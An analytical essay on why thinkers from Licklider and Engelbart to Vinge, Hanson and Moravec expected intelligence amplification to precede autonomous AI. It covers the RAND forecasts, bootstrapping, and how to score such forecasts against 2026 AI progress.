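# Why intelligence amplification was expected to come before autonomous AI, and what the misjudgment teaches

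## What intelligence amplification is, and what it means for it to come first

Intelligence amplification (IA) means increasing what a person can achieve intellectually, through tools, a direct link to a machine or changes to the brain. It is usually contrasted with autonomous AI, a machine that completes intellectual work without a person contributing to the steps. Between 1960 and the 1990s, several influential thinkers expected IA to come first. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, foresaw an "interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances, before machines did so alone. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought IA was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than "pure AI". Many others expected machines to reach that level unaided.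 The statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not exist by the end of the century.

By December 2026 AI systems were settling open mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, often with little human direction. They also wrote most of the code at leading AI companies. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote 80% of the company's code (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Anthropic's securities filing in October put the September share above 90%. No implant, drug or genetic change had given anyone an intellect beyond the human range.

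### Tools, implants and whose intelligence grows

IA comes in two kinds. Tool amplification uses external devices and methods, such as a workstation, a search engine or a chatbot. Direct enhancement changes the brain or body through implants, drugs, genes or embryo selection. Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or write signals into it, count as direct enhancement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg make much the same distinction in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), where they define their subject as the extension of the mind's core capacities through "internal or external information processing systems". They judged that computing had produced the most dramatic gains so far, while nearly all the drugs, gene therapies and implants were still experimental. A forecaster who said IA would come first without saying which kind was therefore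 combining two very different predictions.

Bostrom and Sandberg also distinguish enhancement from therapy, which repairs a specific defect. An implant that lets a paralysed person type again is therapy. They concede that the line is hard to draw in practice, since a person with a naturally poor memory could have it enhanced and still remember less than someone in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. An enhanced person therefore may not be especially able, and confirming a forecast of superhuman people would take much more than a successful enhancement.

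With tools, it is also unclear what has become more intelligent. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a 1962 research report, the engineer Douglas Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplification" because he had no plan to improve anyone's brain. He came to accept it by attributing the amplified intelligence to a whole system, made up of a trained person together with language, artifacts and methods of work. On this view, tools do amplify intelligence, but a person without the artifacts is only as clever as before.

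### Ashby's amplifier

The phrase "intelligence amplification" goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1956 Ashby argued that solving a problem is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selection. Someone solving a number puzzle must pick one number out of all possible numbers, and a child asked to name an object in an intelligence test must pick the right word out of every word available. If intellectual power is the power to select appropriately, a device that multiplies a person's power to select amplifies their intelligence.

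Ashby measured selection in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. Someone who narrows the pack by 2 bits and then by 3 still needs another 0.7 bits to identify the card, however clever the method. This seems to rule out amplification, because selection has to come from some source.

Ashby's solution was to split selection into two stages. A crane driver's arm moves a lever, and fuel provides the power to lift the load. Similarly, a person can use selection to design or choose a machine, which then makes further selections using information from its surroundings. His example is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. Each correction is either up or down, so it is worth one bit. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the owner gets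 36,500 bits of correct selection over the year, an amplification of about 36.

The measure counts selections and ignores how hard they are, so a year of adjusting a water bath's temperature can score higher than a short proof. A bigger problem for deciding whether IA or autonomous AI came first is that the thermostat runs by itself. Its owner gets a thirty-six-fold amplification even though no person contributes to the steps. Ashby accepted that the designer knows the extra selection comes from elsewhere, and that the user is still right to treat the device as an amplifier. He also allowed that a black box which kept giving correct answers to difficult problems would show the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence. His definition of an intelligence amplifier therefore includes autonomous AI, as long as somebody owns the machine, so distinguishing the two requires checking whether the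 person or the machine does the work.

### Four hard cases

Licklider distinguished man-machine systems by what the operator contributed. In older systems, the operator supplied initiative, direction, integration and the criterion of success, and the machine extended an arm or an eye. He called this "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed from an earlier writer. Systems at the other extreme were "humanly extended machines", whose operators mainly did the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate. A human-machine team, in which a person and a machine produce one result together, falls between these extremes. Another test, cruder but often quicker, is whether the result would change if the person were removed from everything after the request.

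A pocket calculator easily counts as tool amplification. Someone using one to prepare a tax return decides which sums to do, knows why, and uses the results. The calculator does the long division alone, so it is autonomous for that operation, but it contributes nothing else to the return. Whether a tool counts as amplifying or autonomous therefore depends on how large a task one considers.

When a person asks a chatbot a question and forwards the answer unread, this is autonomous AI, however clever the sender may look, because the recipient would get the same text if the person were removed after asking the question. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades systems by the role left to the user, runs into the same difficulty. At the fourth of its five levels, the agent turns to the user only for approval or when it meets a failure or a high risk, and the paper lists "meaningless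 approvals" as one of the unsolved problems at that level.

The case also shows how amplification differs from complementarity, in which a team does better than either member would alone. Suppose the person alone can answer 60 questions in 100 and the chatbot 75. The courier scores 75. A conscientious user who reads every answer and sometimes overrules a correct one might score 70, which is ten more than the person would score alone and five fewer than the chatbot would. That user's intelligence has been amplified in any ordinary sense, but the team would have to score above 75 to show complementarity.

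An engineer supervising a coding agent is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code, and used a classifier to attribute each meaningful decision to the person or the machine. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, which set the direction and the criterion (what to do, what counts as done), and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write).

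The person's contribution also seems to matter to the outcome. With the kind of work and its estimated value held constant, sessions whose users appeared to be novices at the task ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, so some of that gap could be an artefact of the rating. The study also left out non-interactive use, where people presumably decide less. In the sessions it describes, the person and the agent work as a human-machine team. If the same agent ran overnight on one instruction with nobody intervening, that would be autonomous AI.

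The label therefore applies to a piece of work, not to a product, and can differ within one project. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open AI model for mathematics and search, core contributors rated AI's autonomy in their own research as high for running experiments and much lower for designing the model's architecture. The report reserves its top level for AI that also chooses the research objectives. Under the looser definition used above, a machine is autonomous if it does all the steps towards a goal somebody else set. Much disagreement about autonomy comes from such differences in definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* had already put The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, at its highest level, where the user can only watch or press an emergency switch.

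Without a test like this, nothing could count against the forecast that IA would come first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) notes that a sceptic can attribute every joint discovery to humans using AI as a tool. Asking whether the work could be done without the person settles most cases, but those where the person checks the AI's work are harder to classify. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, places work that AI executes and people verify in the "human-steered region", because acceptance still rests on human judgement. It seems better to classify these cases by what the check did. A check contributes a step if it finds an error that the machine then has to fix, but not if it only confirms a finished proof.

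The last case is an upload, or whole brain emulation, which is a copy of a particular human brain run as software. If the copy is the same person, running it a thousand times faster is an extreme form of direct enhancement. If it is a machine with that person's memories, it is an autonomous AI that its makers copied rather than designed. This is a dispute about personal identity that can't be settled from a record of who did which step, so forecasts that put uploads first need to be scored as a separate outcome.

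### What "first" can mean

A claim that IA would come first might mean any of four things:

- It would be the first to be widely useful, so that many people got better intellectual results with it than without.
- It would be the first to lead in a given task, such as chess or diagnosis.
- It would be the first to exceed the best humans across most intellectual work. Vinge's talk of superhuman intelligence belongs here.
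- It would be the first to produce most new knowledge, which is closest to Licklider's "main intellectual advances".

Comparing amplified people with "the best humans" requires specifying which tools those humans have. Vinge remarked that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. If so, IA had already surpassed people without tools by 1993. Hardly anyone concluded that superhuman intelligence had arrived, since any other PhD with a workstation could do the same. A fairer baseline is the best people using the tools that were ordinary before the new device appeared. IA would succeed by definition against people with no tools, and could never succeed if the baseline included every new tool as soon as it appeared.

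Mathematics shows how much the choice matters. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a case in which an AI system found a correlation and mathematicians then turned it into a rigorous theorem. In another, a system searched for ways to multiply small matrices and found algorithms that were faster than some of the best human designs. More recently, AI has done a much larger share of the discovery in hard open problems, and mathematicians have then checked, digested and presented the results.

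In mathematics, IA came first if the test is which was useful earlier, because mathematicians were getting better results with machine help well before machines settled major open problems with little direction. But autonomous AI was the first to go beyond what the best mathematicians could do with their ordinary tools across a wide range of hard problems. No augmented mathematician had done so before it. Which produces the most new mathematics depends on whether one counts theorems or weighs them by importance, and on how one divides the credit for joint work.

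### Order, date and confidence

An ordering forecast is a claim about which of two developments will come first, and it need not include a date for either. Vinge did give dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His view that IA was the easier road is close to an ordering forecast but not quite one, because the easier road can still take longer if most of the money and talent goes into the other.

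A forecaster can predict the order of two developments correctly with dates that are far off, or get the order wrong with dates that are nearly right. A forecaster in 1960 might expect IA to pass some mark in 1985 and autonomous AI to pass it in 2000. If the true dates are 2015 and 2025, both guesses miss by at least 25 years, but the order is right. A forecaster in 2015 might expect IA in 2024 and autonomous AI in 2026. If the true dates are 2026 and 2025, neither guess is off by more than two years, but the order is wrong. When two developments arrive almost together, a mistake about their order is weak evidence that the forecaster misunderstood either of them.

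A wrong forecast should also count more against its author if the author was more confident. Calibration is how closely the confidence of forecasts matches how often they prove right. Someone who makes 20 ordering forecasts at 70% confidence is well calibrated if about 14 come true, and overconfident if only 8 do. A single miss at 70% is unremarkable, since 3 in 10 such forecasts should fail. At 99% only 1 in 100 should fail, so a single miss hurts the author's credibility far more.

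This is hard to apply to IA because there is only one outcome to check the forecasts against. Ten writers who all expected augmented people to come first were predicting the same event, often for overlapping reasons, so their forecasts don't count as ten separate trials. A phrase like Vinge's "very likely" also can't be converted into a percentage. Since we can't judge these writers' calibration from the outcome alone, we have to examine their arguments and whether the premises were sound when they wrote.

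## Licklider and Engelbart: what they forecast in the 1960s

When Licklider's paper appeared in March 1960, computers could work only on problems that someone had already formulated. He imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. A week later the computer prints twenty feet of numbers that only suggest a tactic worth simulating, and by then the battle is over. Licklider wanted people to be able to think with a computer as they think with a colleague. Two years later Engelbart, then at the Stanford Research Institute, drew up a research programme for building such a partnership. Both men forecast tool amplification, with screens, keyboards and new ways of working.

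### The fig tree and the interim

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. One kind of fig tree can't reproduce unless a particular species of insect pollinates it, and the insect's larva lives in the tree's ovary, its only source of food. He wrote that no person and computer yet worked together like this, but he hoped they would before many years had passed.

In the partnership Licklider foresaw, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare events that no program had provided for. The machine would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and look things up, all of which he considered "routinizable" work. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary status". He divided the work this way because computers, though fast and accurate, performed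 only one or a few operations at a time under a program fixed in advance. People were slower and more error-prone, but their nervous systems ran many channels at once, and they could reprogram themselves as new information came in.

The division of labour depended on differences between people and computers that Licklider did not expect to last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions. He pointed to a program that already proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students, and made similar mistakes. He therefore conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence". By writing "(other)", he counted himself among them. His analogy of the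 fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it fits the interim but not what he thought would follow, because the tree always needs the wasp.

Licklider based the length of the interim on the work of a study group on Air Force research, which had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem-solving of military significance before 1980. That left twenty years, which he divided into about five to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". If the partnership was ready in 1965, as he assumed, machines would take the lead on their own at some point between 1975 and 2465.

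That range is too wide to be refuted within a normal lifetime, but Licklider did commit himself to an order. There would be an interim in which people and computers made the main advances together, and then machines would make them alone. The forecast would have failed if machines had started making the main advances alone before people had worked closely with them for long, or if people had gone on making those advances without computers. The 1980 date, which he borrowed from the Air Force group, fits this order loosely because the group was estimating something narrower than machine dominance. A machine could solve many military problems unaided while human-machine teams still led in most of science, so 1980 marks at best the point at which the interim might begin to end.

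Licklider's smaller forecasts are easier to check. He predicted that in ten or fifteen years "thinking centers" would combine a library with computing, serve many users over leased lines and connect to one another in a network, which is close to how computing developed. He was too cautious about storage, since he ruled out keeping the full text of scientific papers in computer memory. He was too hopeful about speech recognition. He thought a practically significant system, with a vocabulary of some 2,000 words, was perhaps five years away, but it took decades. He was optimistic partly because, he reported, quite a few researchers expected programs to recognise speech patterns well without much knowledge of how speech works. If they were right, pattern recognition would not remain a human speciality for long, and the machine's "secondary status" would be temporary even in that field.

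### The 85% and the ceiling it implies

Licklider's evidence for how much machines could help came from a small study of himself. He could find no time-and-motion study of technical thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He soon found that his main activity was keeping records, and he settled for less detail than he had planned.

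Licklider spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He took much longer to find information than to digest it, and spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once they were finished. He once had to compare six experiments on how the intelligibility of speech depends on the ratio of speech to noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio the same way, so he needed several hours of calculation to make the results comparable, and then only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

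He concluded that a machine able to take over such work would greatly improve thinking. His figure also implies a limit, which he did not work out. Suppose a task takes one unit of time, of which 0.85 is preparation and 0.15 is thought. If a machine does the preparation *k* times faster and the thinking takes as long as before, the person completes the task

1 / (0.15 + 0.85/*k*)

times as fast. A machine that halves the preparation makes the person 1.7 times faster. Cutting preparation to a tenth gives 4.3, and cutting it to a hundredth gives 6.3. If preparation takes no time at all, the result is 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and no further improvement in the machine can raise it. Computer engineers know the same rule as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

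The number deserves little weight because it rests on one man's rough log of his own days, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. It also depends heavily on the split, since the ceiling would be 4 if preparation took 75% of the time and 20 if it took 95%. It is much more certain that a ceiling exists, because any part of the work that people keep for themselves and do at their old speed limits the speed of the whole.

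A machine could also let people do work they would otherwise not attempt. Licklider was embarrassed to find that he often chose projects based on whether the clerical work was feasible, not whether he was intellectually capable of them. If a study would have needed a year of plotting, he never started it, so it doesn't appear in a log of his time. With a machine he could have done it, and it might have been worth more than everything he did finish. The figure of 6.7 is therefore a limit on how much faster someone can do the same work, not on how much better the work might become.

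The other way past the ceiling is to let the machine do some of the thinking. If it did half of the remaining 15% instantly, the limit would double to about 13-fold. If it did all of it, human work would no longer limit the speedup, and the result would be autonomous AI. Once automating preparation had produced a fivefold gain, most of the remaining improvement would come from reducing the person's share of the work. There was therefore a reason to end the interim, whether or not anyone set out to replace people.

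Probably not all of the 85% was mechanical, either. Reconciling six definitions of a ratio requires understanding what each experimenter measured. Licklider acknowledged "severe problems" here, because the clerical operations came in unpredictable sequences and the computers of 1960 stopped whenever they met an alternative the programmer had not provided for. He considered giving computers goals instead of step-by-step instructions, as people do with one another, and saw two ways to do it. Programs could learn to solve problems and devise their own procedures, or users could call up ready-made routines by name and string them together. He thought the second way was simpler and would probably arrive sooner, but was relatively neglected. The first was AI research, so he was already hoping that better AI would help make the partnership work.

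### Engelbart's system and the brick

Engelbart used "augmenting human intellect" to mean improving a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including ones that had seemed insoluble, and not just speeding up clerical work. He thought a given person's effectiveness was unlikely to be "intelligence limited", and he saw no particular reason to rule out gains comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

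Engelbart starts from the observation that everyone is already augmented, because even an ordinary writer works as part of a system of language, artifacts and methods. Each person has a repertoire of processes arranged in a hierarchy. Writing a memo, for example, involves planning it, developing the content, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it, and each of these steps contains smaller ones. Some steps happen entirely in the head and some entirely in a machine, but most combine the two.

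In such a hierarchy, a small change low down can alter everything above it. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader attached. When the writer passed the reader over a line of old text, the machine would retype it, so a new draft could be made from rearranged pieces of earlier ones. He was more interested in how this would change people's work than in the typing it would save. Writers could put down thoughts in any order and sort them later. They could follow more complicated trains of thought, keep files that had been too much trouble before, and invent procedures that depended on those files.

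Engelbart wanted to test whether the tools people use to handle symbols affect how they think, and he found it easier to make a tool worse than to make one better. He fastened a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. He wrote more slowly and less precisely, had to write larger if he hurried, and tired his untrained hand and arm. He argued that if this had been the best writing tool people could make, record-keeping would have taken a different form, and so would commerce and government. The effort of writing out long calculations and careful arguments, he argued, would also have discouraged people from attempting them.

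The experiment shows that a bad enough tool can hold back thinking, but not that a tool better than the pencil would help thinking by as much. Once writing is no longer the slowest part of the work, making the pencil ten times easier to use helps very little. Engelbart's case therefore also depended on his claim that better means of handling symbols lead people to form better concepts and so to think better. He offered this as a hypothesis and set out to test it.

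Engelbart gave no date by which augmented people would reach any particular level of performance, and he did not say whether they would reach it before machines working alone. The closest he came to a numerical forecast is in a fictional demonstration that takes up much of the report. A researcher called Joe explains that three people working at linked stations seem more than three times as effective as one augmented person, and perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without the computers. If three unaided people do three times the work of one, Joe's figures imply that one augmented person does a little under ten times the work of an unaided one. That is above the ceiling of 6.7, so it would take better thinking as well as quicker preparation. Engelbart had not measured any of this, and presented the scene to convey what might be possible.

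### Bootstrapping and its outcome

In the most ambitious part of his plan, Engelbart proposed to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to help obtain the next. He recommended starting with computer programmers because they could solve realistic problems alone, their material was already in a form that computers could handle, and it was easy to tell whether a program worked. They would also be writing the software for the augmentation system, so each improvement in their tools would make them better at improving the tools. Engelbart called this the "regenerative feature" of the plan, and it later became known as bootstrapping. He thought most people saw little promise in augmentation because they pictured only a "one-pass improvement", in which a new tool makes somebody faster once.

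Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute built much of what he had described, including a working system for writing, linking and sharing documents on screen. In December 1968 he demonstrated it to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration included the first public showing of a mouse, along with hypertext and collaboration over a video link. These ideas are now part of everyday computing. But the group did not pull steadily further ahead of everyone else, as it should have if the gains had compounded strongly. By the late 1970s it had lost its funding and many of its people.

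In a 2008 blog post, *Engelbart As UberTool?*, the economist Robin Hanson used Engelbart's work to test the idea that a group could outstrip the rest of the world by repeatedly improving its own tools. He had just described an imaginary company, UberTool, that does this, and he thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone he knew of to trying it. Engelbart had seen early that computer tools could improve one another unusually quickly, had been right about many of the details, and had led a skilled team for years. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested the team would take over the world. But if a team with these advantages did not outstrip everyone else, Hanson's readers had reason to doubt that other self-improving groups would. In Hanson's view, tools help to improve other tools throughout the economy, and bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly.

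The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the loop had been too weak, because the tools left the human brain unchanged and the brain did most of the work. The 85% figure shows how that can happen. Suppose each new generation of tools halves the time that tool-builders spend on preparation but leaves their thinking time alone. The first generation makes them 1.74 times as fast, but the gains then shrink, with the next four generations multiplying their speed by a further 1.59, 1.41, 1.26 and 1.15.

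Engelbart had an answer to this, in principle. He expected people to get better at their own share of the work, because someone who can handle symbols better can develop better concepts, and can use those concepts to organise still more powerful ways of handling symbols. He also thought that people used much of their limited talent on planning, supervising and keeping track of their own work, which a computer could help with. If each generation of tools had cut thinking time by the same proportion as preparation time, the gains would not have levelled off. The later history of his group suggests that the tools did not cut thinking time, or did not cut it by enough.

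The levelling-off is weak evidence, though, because it has other possible causes. The faster chips, cheaper memory and better displays that the group needed came mostly from companies it did not control, so its pace depended only in small part on its own loop. Its best ideas spread to other laboratories, which raised everyone's productivity and reduced any lead it had. It also lost its support before anyone could see how much further it would get. The plan did not make measurement a priority either. Engelbart had once recommended running controlled experiments with trained subjects from the start of such a programme, but by 1962 he no longer did. Without such experiments, it is hard to say how large the gains were, let alone whether they shrank with each round.

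Engelbart meant to borrow from AI, which he listed alongside psychology, display technology, management science and other fields as a likely source of methods and material for the new tools. In Joe's demonstration the computer, known as the Clerk, checks an argument for inconsistencies and points out weaknesses. When Joe wants to define a new category, the program asks him questions, then proposes a name and a definition. Joe remarks that the computer is "now in the executive seat". Engelbart also suggested that "artificial intelligence" had in a sense been developing for centuries, as people steadily improved their tools.

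The two research programmes therefore shared much of their technology. Progress in AI would improve the Clerk, and a better Clerk would leave less for Joe to do. While machines could manage only some of the steps, a forecaster could reasonably expect augmentation to come first. But the advances that strengthened the team would also bring closer the time when it no longer needed a human.

### What the RAND panels expected

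Licklider and Engelbart advocated the machines they described. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the US Air Force, surveyed a wider range of opinion in the same years. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) collected forecasts from 82 people, mostly engineers, scientists, mathematicians and economists, with a few writers such as Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, receive a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again, without the pressure of arguing face to face with a majority. Six panels each went through four rounds, about two months apart.

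For most developments, respondents gave the year by which they thought the event was 50% likely to have happened. The results report the median of these years and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. Three of the developments bear directly on whether people or machines would reach high intelligence first.

| Development | Panel | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | Automation | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
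| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | Automation | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
| The same link | Science | 2020 | 1990–never |
| Education by recording information directly on the brain | Science | 2600 | 1997–never |

The science panel also considered drugs that raise intelligence, excluding dietary supplements and anything that only temporarily sharpened perception. Gordon and Helmer listed the panel's forecasts in order of their medians. These drugs come after a chemical treatment for hereditary defects, dated 2000, and just before the brain link, dated 2020, so their median lay between those dates. The panel expected drugs that change personality sooner, with widespread and socially accepted use by 1983.

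The respondents agreed much more about when the intelligent machine would arrive than about when the brain link would. Across the whole survey, the middle half of the answers to a question typically spanned about as many years as lay between the present and the median answer. The median for the intelligent machine was 26 years away, so the middle half should have spanned about 26 years, but it spanned 16. The automation panel's answers about the brain link should have spanned about 46 years by the same measure, but they spanned 615. In the science panel, at least a quarter of the respondents thought the link would never happen. Gordon and Helmer warned that such remote dates mean little in themselves, but they do show that the respondents had no common idea of how anyone would build the link.

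Some of the agreement about the machine came from changes to the question. The automation panel first considered when computers would become the most significant source of intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter answered "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this question with the IQ test, and the median answer was 1995. In the last round they explained that a machine would "comprehend" the test if it could respond to questions printed in English, and the median moved to 1990. The panel's membership also changed between rounds, and 42% of participants answered only one of the four questionnaires, so the shift may be partly due to who replied. The panel was predicting when a machine would do well on a test, which is a much lower bar than exceeding the best humans across most intellectual work.

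The RAND panels used "symbiosis" to mean a direct electromechanical connection to the brain, whereas Licklider described desk-top displays, handwriting and speech. The panels' late dates for symbiosis therefore do not mean that they doubted his kind of partnership. In the picture of 1984 that Gordon and Helmer assembled from the forecasts, automated libraries find and reproduce material for researchers, and sophisticated teaching machines are in general use. Their picture of 2000 adds "high-IQ machines". The brain link appears only in their picture of 2100, as "a distinct possibility". Gordon and Helmer also listed an actual symbiosis of man and machine among the ideas that had surprised them.

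As a group, the RAND respondents expected useful tools first, then a machine with a very high test score, and direct enhancement last. This evidence is limited because more than half of the 82 respondents were RAND staff or consultants, and only 19 people answered the automation panel's final questionnaire. Nobody asked them directly which development would come first, and comparing medians can miss a minority who expected the opposite order. A quarter of the automation panel expected the brain link by 1985, before the panel's median date for the IQ machine.

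The dates were too early for both. Machines that could read such a test in ordinary English and score that high arrived only in the 2020s, some three decades after the median forecast. No brain link had extended anyone's intelligence by 2010 or by 2020. But the forecasts correctly put the machines first, while someone who knew only the later enthusiasm for direct links between brains and computers, which Vinge's 1993 essay shared, would expect the opposite order. In the early 1960s, the strongest case for putting augmented people ahead of machines rested on screens, shared files and better working methods, and even its best-known advocate expected machines to overtake augmented people eventually.

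## The 1990s futurists: who put augmented humans first and who did not

By the 1990s a small group of writers expected some kind of mind to surpass the best humans across most intellectual work, perhaps within their own lifetimes. They disagreed about whether it would be an augmented person, a copied brain or a machine. Only a few expected augmented people to come first, and one of the most vocal advocates of augmentation admitted that AI would probably arrive sooner.

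### Vinge's four routes

Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up". Large networks might wake up together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that one could reasonably call them superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. The first route is autonomous AI and the last two are IA. The network route could count as either, depending on how much the users contribute.

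His window of 2005 to 2030 covered all four routes. He based it on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which he thought the first three depended on. A superhuman machine that arrived in that window would therefore confirm his dates without showing that he had picked the easier route.

Vinge thought the software would take many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably not appear until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he cited put hardware parity ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. If parity came towards the end of that range, a thinking machine would arrive late in his window or after it, whereas IA could start from brains that already worked. Vinge never combined the two estimates this way, but they are the closest his essay comes to an argument about timing and not just difficulty.

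His one explicit remark about what would come first concerned the Internet, which he wanted people to treat as a combined human and machine tool. He told the NASA symposium where he first presented the essay that the Internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". By "the Singularity" he meant the creation of superhuman intelligence and the runaway progress that would follow. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly changed version he published in *Whole Earth Review*, he still rated the Internet as the fastest-moving of the projects he proposed but left out that remark, perhaps only to save space.

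Most of his other projects also used external tools to amplify people's abilities. He suggested letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments, building decision software that takes guidance as well as giving it, and designing office networks that would let a group work almost as one organism. He was more guarded about connecting computers directly to the brain. Low-rate links seemed feasible, and even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims. A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but only if surgeons could place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a new high-bandwidth path to a developed brain looked harder still, so he proposed connecting animal embryos while their brains were forming, and he expected no success in the first years. He called IA the easier road without counting on implants arriving soon.

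Vinge's 1993 claim was that IA would be easier to achieve than autonomous AI. He had hoped to find that it was also safer, but concluded only that it might give people more options. Amplified individuals could become "a rather sinister elite", and people have an evolved taste for deadly competition that a newly designed creature might lack.

Twelve years later his emphasis had changed. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) listed AI, the Internet, networks of small devices and two forms of IA as possible paths, and did not rank them. He now recommended trying IA, whether or not it was the easiest path, because it might help researchers keep up as the transition approached and let large numbers of thoughtful people advise on it. He also repeated the objection about evolved aggression and called it valid.

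### Brooks and the team that always wins

Fred Brooks argued for IA without appealing to superhuman minds. He had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and later built graphics systems for chemists at the University of North Carolina. In *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II* (1996), he argued that at any given level of technology, a person and a machine working together can beat a mind-imitating machine working alone. He thought people were better than any existing program at recognising patterns, making evaluations and keeping the whole context in view, while computers were better at calculating and at storing and recalling large amounts of data. A chemist using one of his systems could steer a drug molecule into a protein by hand while the computer worked out the forces between them.

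Brooks went further than Licklider, who expected the partnership to lead only during an interim. Brooks set no end date, because any advance in AI would also be available to the team. A person can always match the machine by passing on its answer, but Brooks meant that people would add something. That claim fails for any task the machine does so well that human help no longer improves the result. He was also comparing two ways of solving hard problems, so a chemist who beat the best program at fitting molecules would support him without being superhuman in Vinge's sense.

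### Hanson's conditional forecast

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considered a third candidate, the uploaded human mind. He supposed that designing an intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks people face. Computers would then match the brain's raw power well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, well enough to predict how each responds to its neighbours. If they could also take a brain apart and record the state and connections of every unit, they could run the model on a computer. It would behave like the original person, although nobody would understand how it thought.

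Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of computer. A programmer who knows the language can translate the code line by line without knowing what the program is for. AI researchers were instead trying to write a new program that did the same job.

Hanson expected tools that amplify human intelligence to arrive well before uploads or AI. Computer-aided people might be many times more productive than unaided ones, and might use artificial memories, visual processors and software agents. Vinge had treated the difficulty of understanding the mind as a reason to prefer IA, but Hanson thought it would delay direct brain enhancement as much as AI, because people who barely understood the brain could not improve it much. He expected the upload era to last until somebody built competitive human-level AI or learned enough to modify brains substantially.

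Hanson called his scenario "rather likely", but it rested on his opening assumption about how hard AI would be. He based that assumption on his impression from nine years of AI research, and said in a footnote that many AI researchers disagreed. Suppose a reader gave a 60% chance that AI would prove that hard, and a 70% chance that uploads would come first if it did. That reader would give uploads only a 42% chance of arriving first by this route. Hanson gave no such figures, and he spent most of the paper on what would follow if uploads did come first.

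Much of what followed came from copying uploads. An uploaded contract lawyer willing to work for little could be copied until lawyers' wages fell close to the lowest pay that she, or any equally capable upload, would accept. This economy of copied people would not apply if AI came first, though Hanson thought his advice to diversify investments still would.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and the machines-first view

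The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to match people and then to succeed them. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, and in *Robot* (1999) he put human-level robots at around 2040. He took uploading seriously and described how it might be done, but the surgeon in his account is a robot, so a machine capable of extraordinarily delicate work would have to exist before the first person could be copied. The machines that succeed humanity in his account need not destroy it. Vinge, summarising one of Moravec's scenarios in 1998, described a gradual transition in which unaltered people keep the Earth and harsh competition prevails everywhere else.

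The inventor Ray Kurzweil also put machines first, but expected people to merge with them. Miller (1999), in *When Humans are Obsolete*, counted Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* among three new books that had revived the idea of a machine more intelligent than people. Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the raw computing power of a human brain by about 2019. In his forecast for 2029, machines are at least close to human intelligence, and implants to improve memory and reasoning are becoming available. By 2099, humans and computers are no longer clearly distinct. Enhanced humans in this sequence catch up with machines that already exist, even though the ending resembles IA.

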